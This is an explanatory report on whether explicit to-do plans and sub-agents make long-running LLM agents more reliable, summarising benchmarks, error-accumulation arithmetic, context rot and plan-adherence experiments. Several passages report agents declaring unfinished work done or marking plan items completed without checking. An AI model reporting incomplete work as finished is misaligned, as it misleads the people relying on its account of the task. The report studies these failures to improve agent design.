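# Explicit plans and sub-agents in LLM agents: do they make long tasks more reliable?

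## What are planning agents and delegating agents, and why might long tasks need them?

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that works through a task by taking actions and reading their results. It may run commands, edit files or search the web, and some tasks that people now give agents take hours. Two designs are meant to keep an agent on task for that long. A planning agent writes down the steps of the task and updates the list as it works. A delegating agent hands parts of the task to other agents and continues from what they send back. Both designs add work. The model must write and reread its plan, and several agents usually cost more to run than one. Whether the extra work makes long tasks more reliable has to be tested, and the answer depends on why long tasks fail.

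### How an agent works

A language model takes in a text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything that should influence its output has to be in its current input, called the context. The maximum length of the context, called the context window, ranges from roughly 200,000 tokens in some recent models to a million in others.

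Everything else is ordinary software. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word harness for this layer of tools, memory, permission checks and feedback around the model. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command or open a file, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle of reasoning, action and observation is known as ReAct, after a method published by Yao and colleagues in 2022. It is still the standard loop. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a test harness built on it. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit on time, money or steps.

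An agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and their results. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes each action as drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the whole trajectory so far. Earlier mistakes are part of that trajectory, so they affect later choices.

### One task, three designs

Suppose an agent has to rebuild delta, a command-line program that displays the differences between versions of a file. The agent gets the user documentation and a working copy of the program, which it can run but not look inside. It must write new source code for a program that behaves the same way.

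An agent in a plain loop reads the documentation, tries the original on a few inputs, writes a first version, compares the outputs and fixes any differences. Its only record of what it has finished and what it meant to come back to is the text in its context. After several hundred steps, a remark such as "colour settings still to do" may be far back in that text, among compiler messages.

A planning agent starts by writing a list of subtasks, such as handling the command-line options, printing a simple comparison, adding syntax highlighting and checking the error messages. This stored list, with a status for each item, is called an explicit plan. The harness keeps showing it to the model, so the open items stay in view however long the record of earlier steps gets. A model can also plan in its reasoning without a stored list, so Fan and colleagues note that switching the list off measures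 the value of the list, not of planning in general.

In the delegating design, a main agent, the orchestrator, divides the program into parts and starts a sub-agent for each, perhaps one for the options and one for the highlighting. Each sub-agent starts with only a brief in its context, a message with instructions and background. It runs its own loop and returns a report. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes the sub-agents in OpenAI's coding agent Codex as working in parallel on the same files as the main agent. Delegating adds a few reports to the orchestrator's context instead of hundreds of commands and their output. But the orchestrator then usually knows only what the report contains about the work, and the sub-agent knows only what the brief and the files contain about the task. An orchestrator can also keep an explicit plan, which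 combines the two designs.

### The benchmarks

Four sets of test tasks recur in this research:

- SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix 500 real problems that users reported in existing software projects, a set that people have checked for soundness.
- Terminal-Bench asks an agent to complete whole tasks by typing commands in a terminal.
- NL2Repo asks an agent to write an entire Python library from a single specification document, and scores it with the original library's tests.
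- ProgramBench poses the delta task for 200 programs, and scores the result with hidden tests that compare the new program's behaviour with the original's.

Current models solve most shorter tasks but do less well on longer ones. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 89.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 75.3% on NL2Repo. ProgramBench, which asks models to rebuild whole programs, is harder still. Its median original program has 8,635 lines of code, and its median task has 770 tests. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues introduced it in May (*ProgramBench*, 2026), none of nine models fully rebuilt a single program. By November, a single agent with GPT-6.1 Sol passed an average of 79.5% of the hidden tests on 30 ProgramBench tasks that Lyu and colleagues drew at random, but a program that passes most of its tests can still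 lack something its users need.

### Errors accumulate

The simplest explanation for why long tasks fail is that each additional step is another chance to make an error. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it can catch and repair 80% of its errors, only one step in 500 leaves an unrepaired error, and its chance of success rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

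Both figures assume that every step is equally likely to fail and that the steps are independent, so a mistake at step 10 doesn't make one at step 50 more likely. The second figure also assumes that each repair succeeds or fails independently. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same assumptions about steps, but without repair, to derive that an agent with step accuracy p can manage a task of ln s / ln p steps at a target success rate s. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps.

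Is 80% a realistic repair rate? Duan and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors by agents on web and desktop tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%. In *LH-Bench* (2026), coding agents that turned visual designs into web pages recovered from 415 of 590 errors, or 70%. They repaired over 85% of the errors that came with a precise message from a compiler or build tool, and one of six configuration errors. Keeping the invented 1% error rate and putting these repair rates into the formula gives:

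| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| 52% (Duan and colleagues) | 62% | 143 |
| 70% (*LH-Bench*) | 74% | 233 |
| 80% | 82% | 346 |

Repairing errors therefore matters about as much as avoiding them. Repairing 80% of errors instead of none improves the final result as much as cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.2%. Successful repair depends largely on whether the agent reacts to signs of trouble at all. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

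Real steps depend on each other, however. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) had ten coding agents build software features in successive stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. They met a stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed, but only 22.6% of the time when it had failed. Part of that gap must arise because some features are hard at every stage. But 72.9% of the failed later stages contained inherited defects, and in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. An 80% repair rate looks very optimistic for mistakes that produce no error message.

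The risk per step is not constant either. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual curve of success against task length cannot show whether the risk is constant, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that changes during the task. Zhao then tested the steps directly by giving two open models the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which the two versions shared. The longer lists of data in the prompt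 seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

Dividing a task among sub-agents does not by itself make it more likely to succeed. Five sub-agents with 20 steps each, all of which must succeed, have the same 37% chance as one agent with 100 steps. Delegation improves the odds only if the sub-agents make fewer mistakes per step or catch more of them. A plan also has to reduce mistakes or help catch them, and a wrong item in the plan adds an error that carries over into later steps.

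### The context fills up and degrades

A sub-agent may make fewer mistakes because it starts with a short context. Long tasks produce a lot of text. In the tests for *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the specification averaged 18,800 tokens, and about 180 turns of work added about 90,000 more. If the context outgrows the window, the harness has to cut some of the text or stop the run.

Performance can decline well before that point. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for Codex, calls this decline by its common name, context rot, and recommends sub-agents to keep test logs and other noisy output away from the main agent. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, measured it in four open models that answered difficult questions by searching. As trajectories grew longer, accuracy fell sharply, and the agents increasingly gave up or offered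 a wrong answer they had marked as doubtful, long before the window was full. Hard questions take longer, which would produce some of this pattern without context rot, but giving up and offering doubtful answers were also common when a model failed on questions it usually got right.

The researchers' interventions provide stronger evidence. The model GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs on one benchmark in one of these two ways. Prompting it to keep searching reduced this only to 57.8%. Compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary, reduced it to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. With compaction, however, the agent made more than twice as many tool calls, and 41.6% of runs now ended without any answer.

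A long context may do little harm by itself. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of puzzles with irrelevant ones until the context reached about 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 scored 2.2 percentage points lower than it did with about 99,000 tokens, but the difference was not statistically significant. Xia and colleagues found that agents gave up more often as traces of failed attempts accumulated, even among trajectories of similar length. Both results would make sense if an agent's own failures do more harm than irrelevant text, but the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

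*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) attributes failures on long tasks to the number of steps instead of the length of the context. On short synthetic tasks with older models such as GPT-4o-mini, trimming the context made success fall faster as steps were added. But the trimming also removed the agents' own earlier reasoning, so the experiment may mainly show the harm from losing information that the task still needs. Sub-agents could have the same problem, since they start without the record of earlier steps.

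### Agents stop too early

An agent working alone decides when it has finished, and it is often wrong. Lyu and colleagues read all 17 runs of a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent on seven hard ProgramBench tasks. Every run stopped right after one of the agent's own checks had passed. While rebuilding skeema, a database tool, the agent never tested its program against a database. On atlas, another database tool, it stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing. An explicit plan might help by keeping unfinished items in view, and an orchestrator might help by having sub-agents test each part separately.

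Newer models are less prone to quitting early. In the 2025 tests for *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 failed to declare the task finished in 84.5% of cases, typically because it stopped to wait for a user's reply. On atlas, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent reaches 88%. Over sixteen hard tasks, it worked for an average of 67 minutes and passed 73.5% of the tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 32 minutes and passed 56.4%. A design that works mainly by keeping agents from quitting early will help such a model less.

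### What reliability means

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety (limiting the harm failures do). Studies of plans and sub-agents rarely measure all four. Here, reliability means only how often an agent succeeds and how consistently it does so when it repeats the same task.

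An average success rate measures how often an agent succeeds, but not how consistently it solves the same task. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, while another solves every task on half of its attempts. Both average 50%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent and can't predict when the second will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

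Real agents fall in between. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for a working day and ran each of 100 tasks three times. The best agent succeeded on 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times. If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 97% at least once and 32% all three times, so it must have been more reliable on some tasks than on others.

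Inconsistency also makes the designs hard to compare. When Lyu and colleagues ran the same setup twice on the same ProgramBench task, the two scores differed by about 7 percentage points on average. If one run with sub-agents beats one run without them by that much, the gap is not evidence that the sub-agents helped.

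## How does an agent keep an explicit plan, and does it go on using it?

An explicit plan may be text the model writes once before acting, a to-do list it updates with a tool, or a file that remains after the session ends. These forms differ in whether the model can revise the plan and in how long the plan stays in its context.

### Plans written before acting

Plan-and-Solve (Lei Wang and colleagues, 2023) only added an instruction to the prompt, asking the model to devise a plan for a problem and then carry it out step by step, all in one answer. ReWOO (Binfeng Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to tools by having the model write out every tool call in advance, with placeholders for results it did not have yet. To find the age of a film's director, it might plan to search for the director's name, store the answer as #E1, and then search for the birth date of #E1. A program ran the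 calls, and the model read all the results together at the end. This saved tokens because the model did not reread a growing record after every call. But if the first search found the wrong film, the second would still run, using the wrong director's name.

An agent in a ReAct loop can revise its plan after each result. For that it needs somewhere to keep the current version.

### A to-do list that the model updates

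Fan and colleagues published the complete text of their planning component, which is built around a tool called `update_plan`. It works as follows:

1. The harness gives the model a standing instruction. For any task of about three steps or more, its first action must be to call `update_plan` and break the task into steps.
2. On the first turn, when no plan exists yet, the harness adds a reminder that repeats this demand.
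3. The model sends a list. Each item has a description and a status: pending, in progress or completed. Exactly one item should be in progress at a time.
4. Before every later turn, the harness adds the current list to the model's input. It does not store this copy in the history.
5. To tick off a step or add a new one, the model sends the complete list again, and the new list replaces the old one.

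If the list takes up 150 tokens and the harness stored a copy every turn, a run of 300 turns (the limit in these experiments) would accumulate about 45,000 tokens of plans, nearly all out of date. Keeping the list outside the history avoids this buildup and also protects the list from compaction.

In this invented trace, an agent is rebuilding delta:

| Turn | Plan in the model's input | What the agent does |
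|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, only the reminder to write one | Calls `update_plan` with four items |
| 2 | Options: in progress. Comparison, highlighting, error messages: pending | Runs the original program's help command |
| 41 | Unchanged | Passes its own tests of the options, then re-sends the list with options completed and comparison in progress |
| 67 | Options: completed. Comparison: in progress. Highlighting, error messages: pending | Discovers that the original reads colours from a configuration file, then re-sends the list with a fifth item |
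| 180 | Options, comparison, highlighting: completed. Error messages: in progress. Configuration file: pending | Works on the error messages |

By turn 180, a summary may have replaced the turns where the agent found the configuration file. The list still contains the item, but only as a few words. If the summary leaves out the file's layout, the agent has to work it out again.

Nothing in the design checks the list against the work, so "completed" means only that the model marked the item that way. If the agent ticked off the options too early at turn 41, every later input contains the mistake.

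Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar to-do tool with the same three statuses and the same rule about having one item in progress at a time. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company's newest models no longer need examples of how to use such tools, because the status names are already a hint.

### Plans kept in files

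The `update_plan` list exists only in memory, so the plan must also be saved to disk if work is to continue in a new session with an empty context. Anthropic published a design for this in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* in November 2025. It had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could not build a good web application from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", its chat site. The agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context with a feature half-built, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see how much already existed, and declare the unfinished job done.

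In Anthropic's solution, the first session only prepares the work. The agent writes a list of features, a progress log and a script that starts the application, then saves a first version in Git, a program that records changes to the code. For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 features, all marked as failing at first. An agent that reads the list can see which features still fail, so it is unlikely to mistake an application with only 60 working features for a finished one.

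In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) described the sessions that follow. The agent reads the progress log, starts the application and checks that it still works. It then picks one failing feature, builds it and tests it in a browser. If the test succeeds, the agent saves the code and marks the feature as passing. The next session begins with an empty context. The team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. Anthropic's prompting guide for the Claude 4 models also recommends a structured file for the status of each test, but free text for notes on progress and next steps.

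This sets a stricter condition for ticking off an item than `update_plan` does, but the same agent still runs the test and changes the mark. A detailed list can also lock in early mistakes. Wilson noted that later sessions sometimes had to carry out bad design decisions from the initial feature list. In a March 2026 follow-up, Anthropic therefore had a planning agent write only a high-level specification and a separate agent test the results. With Opus 4.6, it also dropped the rule of building one feature at a time, though the agents still shared information through files. All of this comes from a developer's experience with its own models. It explains the files' design, but Anthropic did not run a controlled test of whether they help.

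### Do agents follow their plans?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores plan adherence separately from task success, because an agent can follow a bad plan faithfully or succeed after abandoning a good one. A judge breaks the agent's declared plan into steps and scores how many the agent completed, on a scale from 0 (not meaningfully followed) to 3 (followed almost completely). Retries and extra actions don't lower the score unless they displace a planned step. If the agent explicitly revises its plan, the judge uses the revised version.

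Agents do depart from their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 trajectories of the coding agent SWE-agent, with four models and eight variations of a plan, and found that repeating the plan periodically can reduce violations. This supports the decision to show the `update_plan` list before every turn. However, these agents received their plans as instructions, and an agent may treat a plan it wrote itself differently.

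Without an explicit plan, the agents followed workflows they had learned in training, so it is hard to tell from an agent's actions whether a plan influenced them. An agent that finds the faulty code, edits it and runs the tests may be following its plan or doing what it would have done without one.

### Comparing runs with and without the plan

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, instead looked for the plan's influence inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces lists of numbers, called hidden states, which the next layer processes. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers. If a plan influences the model's next action, the hidden states just before that action should depend on whether the plan is in the context.

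To test this, Mehta and Datta used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household in which an agent might have to find a mug, heat it and put it on a shelf. Just before the second action, the harness prompted the agent for a step-by-step plan. This request and the agent's answer, together called the plan exchange, stayed in the history for the rest of the task. They recorded the hidden states before each action.

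They then replayed the run with the plan exchange cut out. The model received the same thoughts, actions and observations as before, and the researchers recorded its hidden states again but discarded its output. Both versions therefore stayed on the same trajectory. This method is called replay pairing. For a hidden state h_A with the plan exchange and h_B without it, the difference is

contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B),

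where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The contrast is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Before the plan exchange, when the inputs were identical, the contrast was almost zero. Averaged over 80 tasks and 15 of the model's layers, it was 0.453 at the first action after the exchange and 0.110 at the second, a 4.1-fold fall. The pattern was similar for all six types of task, and for plans of three or four steps and of six to eight. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the contrast fell 5.6-fold.

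On a set of 15 tasks, the contrast for Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before each action, instead grew to about 0.13 by the last measured actions. A rapid fall is therefore not universal among LLM agents. Qwen3-32B's trajectories were also longer, so this comparison cannot establish whether the reasoning made the difference.

### What replay pairing cannot show

A plan can influence an action only through text in the context, and replay pairing estimates how much difference one piece of that text makes. The fall after one step therefore does not show that Llama forgets its plan. An earlier version of *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) presented the fall as evidence that agents do not carry plans forward as persistent state, but in the latest version Mehta and Datta explicitly reject the idea that the method can show forgetting.

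It is an imprecise measure even of that difference, because removing the exchange also shortens the input and shifts the position of everything after it. At the first action, the model has just answered a request for a plan in one version but not in the other, which could change the hidden states whatever the plan contained. By the second action, both inputs end with the same thought, action and observation, which alone could make the hidden states more alike. Isolating the effect of the plan's content would require further controls, such as replacing the plan with filler text of the same length or shuffling its steps.

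The replay without the plan can also still contain parts of it. Suppose the agent's first thought after planning is "I have the mug, so next I'll heat it in the microwave." The replay includes this thought, which restates part of the plan. A small difference between the replays with and without the plan may then mean that the rest of the record already contains what matters in the plan.

Reasoning models make the leak worse because they often restate the plan. Mehta and Datta tried deleting the reasoning from only the version without the plan, but then the two versions differed even before the plan existed. They also stopped relying on a 12.4-fold fall that the first version of their paper had reported for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, because the program for that experiment had put the plan's text into both versions.

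Because the researchers discarded the output of the replay, the method cannot show whether the agent would have acted differently without the plan. In 74% of 31 runs in which an LLM judge found that the agent had strayed from its plan, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the agent first strayed. But the contrast generally falls early in Llama's runs, so it would often fall before the agent strayed even if the two were unrelated.

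### Removing the plan from the context

In a separate test, Mehta and Datta cut text from the context during the run, so the loss could affect what the agent did. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four conditions:

| What the model could see | Successful runs (of 150) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| System prompt and last four messages | 33 | 22.0% |
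| The same, plus the plan exchange | 31 | 20.7% |
| System prompt and last four messages, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 | 24.7% |

The drop of 34.7 percentage points followed a cut that removed most of the agent's earlier actions and observations along with the plan, and putting the plan back did not help. After such a cut, an agent may still have the goal of finding a mug but no record of which cupboards it has searched. The first version of the paper attributed the drop to removing the plan.

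The researchers did not keep the results for individual tasks, so they report no margins of error. A rough calculation suggests that the large drop is real, because it would be about three standard errors even if the five runs on each task counted as only one. The three shortened conditions differ by at most six runs out of 150, which could easily be chance. So the test cannot rule out that a plan helps a little when the context is short, or that it helps more when the agent also keeps the facts it needs. But the plan alone clearly did not make up for the missing history.

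Showing the plan again did not help in another of their experiments either. On 30 ALFWorld tasks, agents reminded repeatedly solved at most one task more or fewer than agents without reminders. This seems to conflict with Hirzel and Jabbarvand's finding that reminders reduce violations. Reminders may matter less in ALFWorld because its plans have only three to eight steps, while fixing software takes longer and gives an agent more chances to drift from the plan. The benefit may also depend on the model, since `update_plan` clearly raised success only for the weakest of the four models Fan and colleagues tested.

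Mehta and Datta recommend preserving the goal, constraints, recent observations, important tool results and unfinished subgoals as well as the plan. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the to-do list holds the steps, while the compaction prompt instructs the model to summarize the files touched, the errors and their fixes, and the current state. Anthropic's design keeps more of this information on disk, in a progress log and a Git history that record what earlier sessions did. The agent also tests the application at the start of each session, so it does not have to rely on the record alone.

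## Does adding a plan raise the success rate?

To isolate the effect of the `update_plan` list, Fan and colleagues had four models attempt the same tasks in the same harness with and without it. The runs without the list also left out its tool and all the instructions and reminders about it. With the list, the success rate clearly rose only for the weakest model.

### One harness, with and without the list

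Three of the models belong to Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family and have 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. The fourth, Mistral-Medium-3.5, has 128 billion. Each model attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In each pair of figures below, the first is from runs without the list and the second is from runs with it. Costs are averages per task.

| Model | SWE-bench success | SWE-bench cost | Terminal-Bench success | Terminal-Bench cost |
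|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

Every task appears in both sets of runs, so Fan and colleagues could use McNemar's paired test. It considers only the tasks where the two runs had different outcomes, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Only the 30B model's gain on SWE-bench, from 68 solved problems to 126, was statistically significant. Its gain on Terminal-Bench was four tasks.

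The test could easily miss a small effect. Suppose the list changed the 550B model's outcome on 75 of the 500 SWE-bench problems. Chance alone could produce a net difference of up to about 17 problems, or 3.4 percentage points, in either direction. But the test is unlikely to have missed a large benefit. Fan and colleagues also ran the models with the list under four other ways of managing the same context window. On SWE-bench, each of the three larger models did slightly better without the list than in any of the five configurations with it.

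On SWE-bench, the list cut costs by about 30% for the two strongest models. The 550B model's cost per solved problem fell from $4.88 to $3.54, but the 30B model's rose from about $0.15 to $0.36. The 120B model without a list cost more per solved problem, about $0.54, than the 30B model with one, but it solved nearly twice as many problems.

### Why the weakest model gained

To find out what the list changed, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each step, such as finding the faulty code, editing it or checking the result. These labels matched those of human annotators about 94% of the time. The last column in this table, again for SWE-bench, is a calculation from their figures:

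| Model | Median turns | Runs that ended without an edit | Success among runs with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 5 → 40 | 68.6% → 27.8% | 43% → 35% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 27 → 33 | 15.6% → 24.4% | 55% → 58% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 108 → 74 | 1.4% → 2.4% | 69% → 67% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68 → 53 | 2.0% → 1.2% | 70% → 69% |

Without the list, the 30B model stopped before attempting a fix in most runs, usually while still looking for the faulty code. With the list, it attempted a fix more than twice as often, but the share of attempted fixes that worked fell from 43% to 35%, perhaps because the additional attempts were on harder problems. There was less early stopping to prevent on Terminal-Bench, where only 10.7% of this model's runs without the list ended without any code.

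So the list may have worked mainly as a prompt to keep going. A weak model might also persist if the harness only reminded it before every turn that the task was unfinished. Fan and colleagues did not test such a reminder without a list, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the listed steps from that of the reminder.

The 120B model ended more runs without an edit when it had the list, which would explain why its success rate did not rise. Part of that increase may be chance, because the matched comparison happened to use the list configuration with the highest share of such runs. In the other four configurations with the list, the share ranged from 16.6% to 21.6%.

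The 550B model and Mistral almost always made an edit, with or without the list, but they checked their work less afterwards when they had the list. Their success rates barely changed, so most of the dropped checks must have been unnecessary. A list with every item ticked off may prompt the model to stop. *FlowPlan* (2026), a planning method for coding agents, uses this idea deliberately. It compares the structure of the edited code with the planned changes to give the agent an explicit criterion for being finished.

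When these two models failed, they had usually found the right lines but written the wrong fix. This was the first error in 58% of the 550B model's failures without the list and 65% with it. A list item such as "fix the parser" reminds the model of the task, but the model still has to work out what is wrong with the parser.

### How far the result carries

SWE-bench problems are short compared with rebuilding a whole program, and running fewer checks could do more harm on longer tasks. In Lyu and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped as soon as one of its own checks passed. A written plan could help such an agent by showing which parts are untested, or hurt it by making the work look finished.

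The experiment also included no closed frontier models. The best model it tested solved 69% of SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Opus 5 solves 96%, so a plan could raise Opus 5's score on that benchmark by at most four percentage points. The experiment doesn't show whether plans help frontier models on harder tasks.

Fan and colleagues tested only one planning prompt, which required a list, and one context setting, a 128,000-token window with compaction. If a list keeps the agent's goals available after older text is removed, it might matter more in a smaller window. They also ran each task only once per setting, so the results cannot show whether a list makes an agent more consistent.

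### Following a plan is not the same as succeeding

The three larger models might have gained nothing because they ignored their lists. But an agent can also follow a plan closely without succeeding more often. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) measured both plan-following and success in the same runs.

The tasks covered simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and office, travel and banking work from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each task required two pieces of information that the agent could look up in either order. For each task, GPT-5.4 mini prepared two plans that differed only in which lookup came first. For a hotel search, for example, one plan might check ratings first and the other prices. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash then each attempted 40 tasks three times with each plan and three times without a plan, making 1,080 runs in total.

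To measure how well a plan steers the agent, call the two pieces of information A and B. The measure is

control = P(A first | plan puts A first) − P(A first | plan puts B first).

It is 100 percentage points if the agent always follows the plan's order and 0 if the order has no effect. These are some of the results:

| Tasks and model | Control (points) | Success without a plan | Success with A first | Success with B first |
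|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.9 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 59.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.3 | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

Across the nine combinations of model and task type, adding a plan changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 points. In the shop and airline tasks, control was at least 82 points, but every 95% confidence interval for the change in success included or touched zero. The largest drop was for Gemini on AgentDojo, where the plans steered the first lookup least. That group had only 12 tasks, and the drop corresponds to seven failures in 36 runs.

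The order of the two lookups made little difference, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose tasks in which either order was acceptable. Comparing the plans with no plan is more informative, since the plans also contained guidance on the rest of the task. But the agents needed only about 4 to 12 tool calls on average, so they had little opportunity to lose track of what they were doing. The experiment also had only 12 to 15 tasks of each type, so it could miss a useful benefit or a serious harm.

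An agent that follows a plan can also use more tokens without clearly succeeding more often. In the airline tasks, Gemini used about 91,000 tokens per run without a plan and 134,000 to 139,000 with one, while its success rate stayed between 31% and 33%. By contrast, Fan and colleagues found savings for their stronger models.

When an agent is tested with and without a plan, the plan can seem to hardly matter if it matches what the agent would have done anyway. This is the "default trap" of the title. In a larger set of shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, 84.9% when there was no plan, and 0.3% when the plan put B first. The first two figures alone would not show that Luna was following its plans. An agent's default can also depend on something as minor as the layout of a list. In a further experiment, reversing the order of the customer's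 records lowered the share of runs in which Luna chose A without a plan from 96.7% to zero.

A similar overlap could explain why the list did so little for Fan and colleagues' larger models. The models wrote their own plans, and a capable model's plan probably resembles what it would have done without one, so the plan can guide every step without changing the result.

One sentence of a plan can also be enough to steer an agent. When Li, Ning and Kong gave agents only the sentence about what to look up first, control in the shop and airline tasks was 87 to 100 points, compared with 80 to 100 for the whole plan. The fact that an agent follows a plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan's other steps are useful.

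An agent can follow a workable plan and still fail because it is wrong about the situation. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model set subgoals and another carry them out in grid puzzles, including Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one case, the acting model misread a box's position by one column and pushed the box into a spot it could not be recovered from. Of the failed runs, 31.1% departed from the subgoals, but in 85.0% the two models disagreed at least once about the state of the puzzle.

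Disagreements are common, so the 85% figure alone does not establish that they cause failures. Even with Claude Opus 5 in both roles, the models disagreed at 26.5% of handovers. At that rate, about 84% of runs with six independent handovers would include at least one disagreement. An experiment that reduced disagreements provides stronger evidence. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and its partner GPT-5.6 Terra the true state of the puzzle, disagreements fell from 61.9% to 7.3% of handovers and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Correct facts would probably help a single agent too, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing disagreement. The result is consistent with Mehta and Datta's finding that a plan cannot make up for missing information about what has happened so far.

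### Do better plans help more?

If a model's own plan adds little to what it already knows, a plan from a model trained to write plans might add more. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) tested this on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. One copy of Llama-3.3-70B, the planner, turned a request, such as following a software project's top contributor, into a few high-level steps. Another copy, the executor, carried out those steps by clicking and typing.

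The hard part was obtaining good plans to train on. A model that has never seen a website can only guess at the steps, so the researchers worked backwards. They collected successful runs, had another model write the plan that each run would have fulfilled, and used these plans as patterns for 15,000 more. The success rates were:

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
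| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained on the benchmark's 1,113 example plans | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| Trained on all the additional plans as well | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Also trained to write a new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| The same, with written reasoning in both models | not tested | 57.6% |

For executors already trained on the websites, a bad plan was worse than none. Plans from the untrained planner lowered the trained executor's success rate from 37.0% to 23.6%, and lowered that of an executor trained only on the benchmark's own examples from 36.4% to 17.2%. The untrained executor improved even with these poor plans, much as the weakest model did in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

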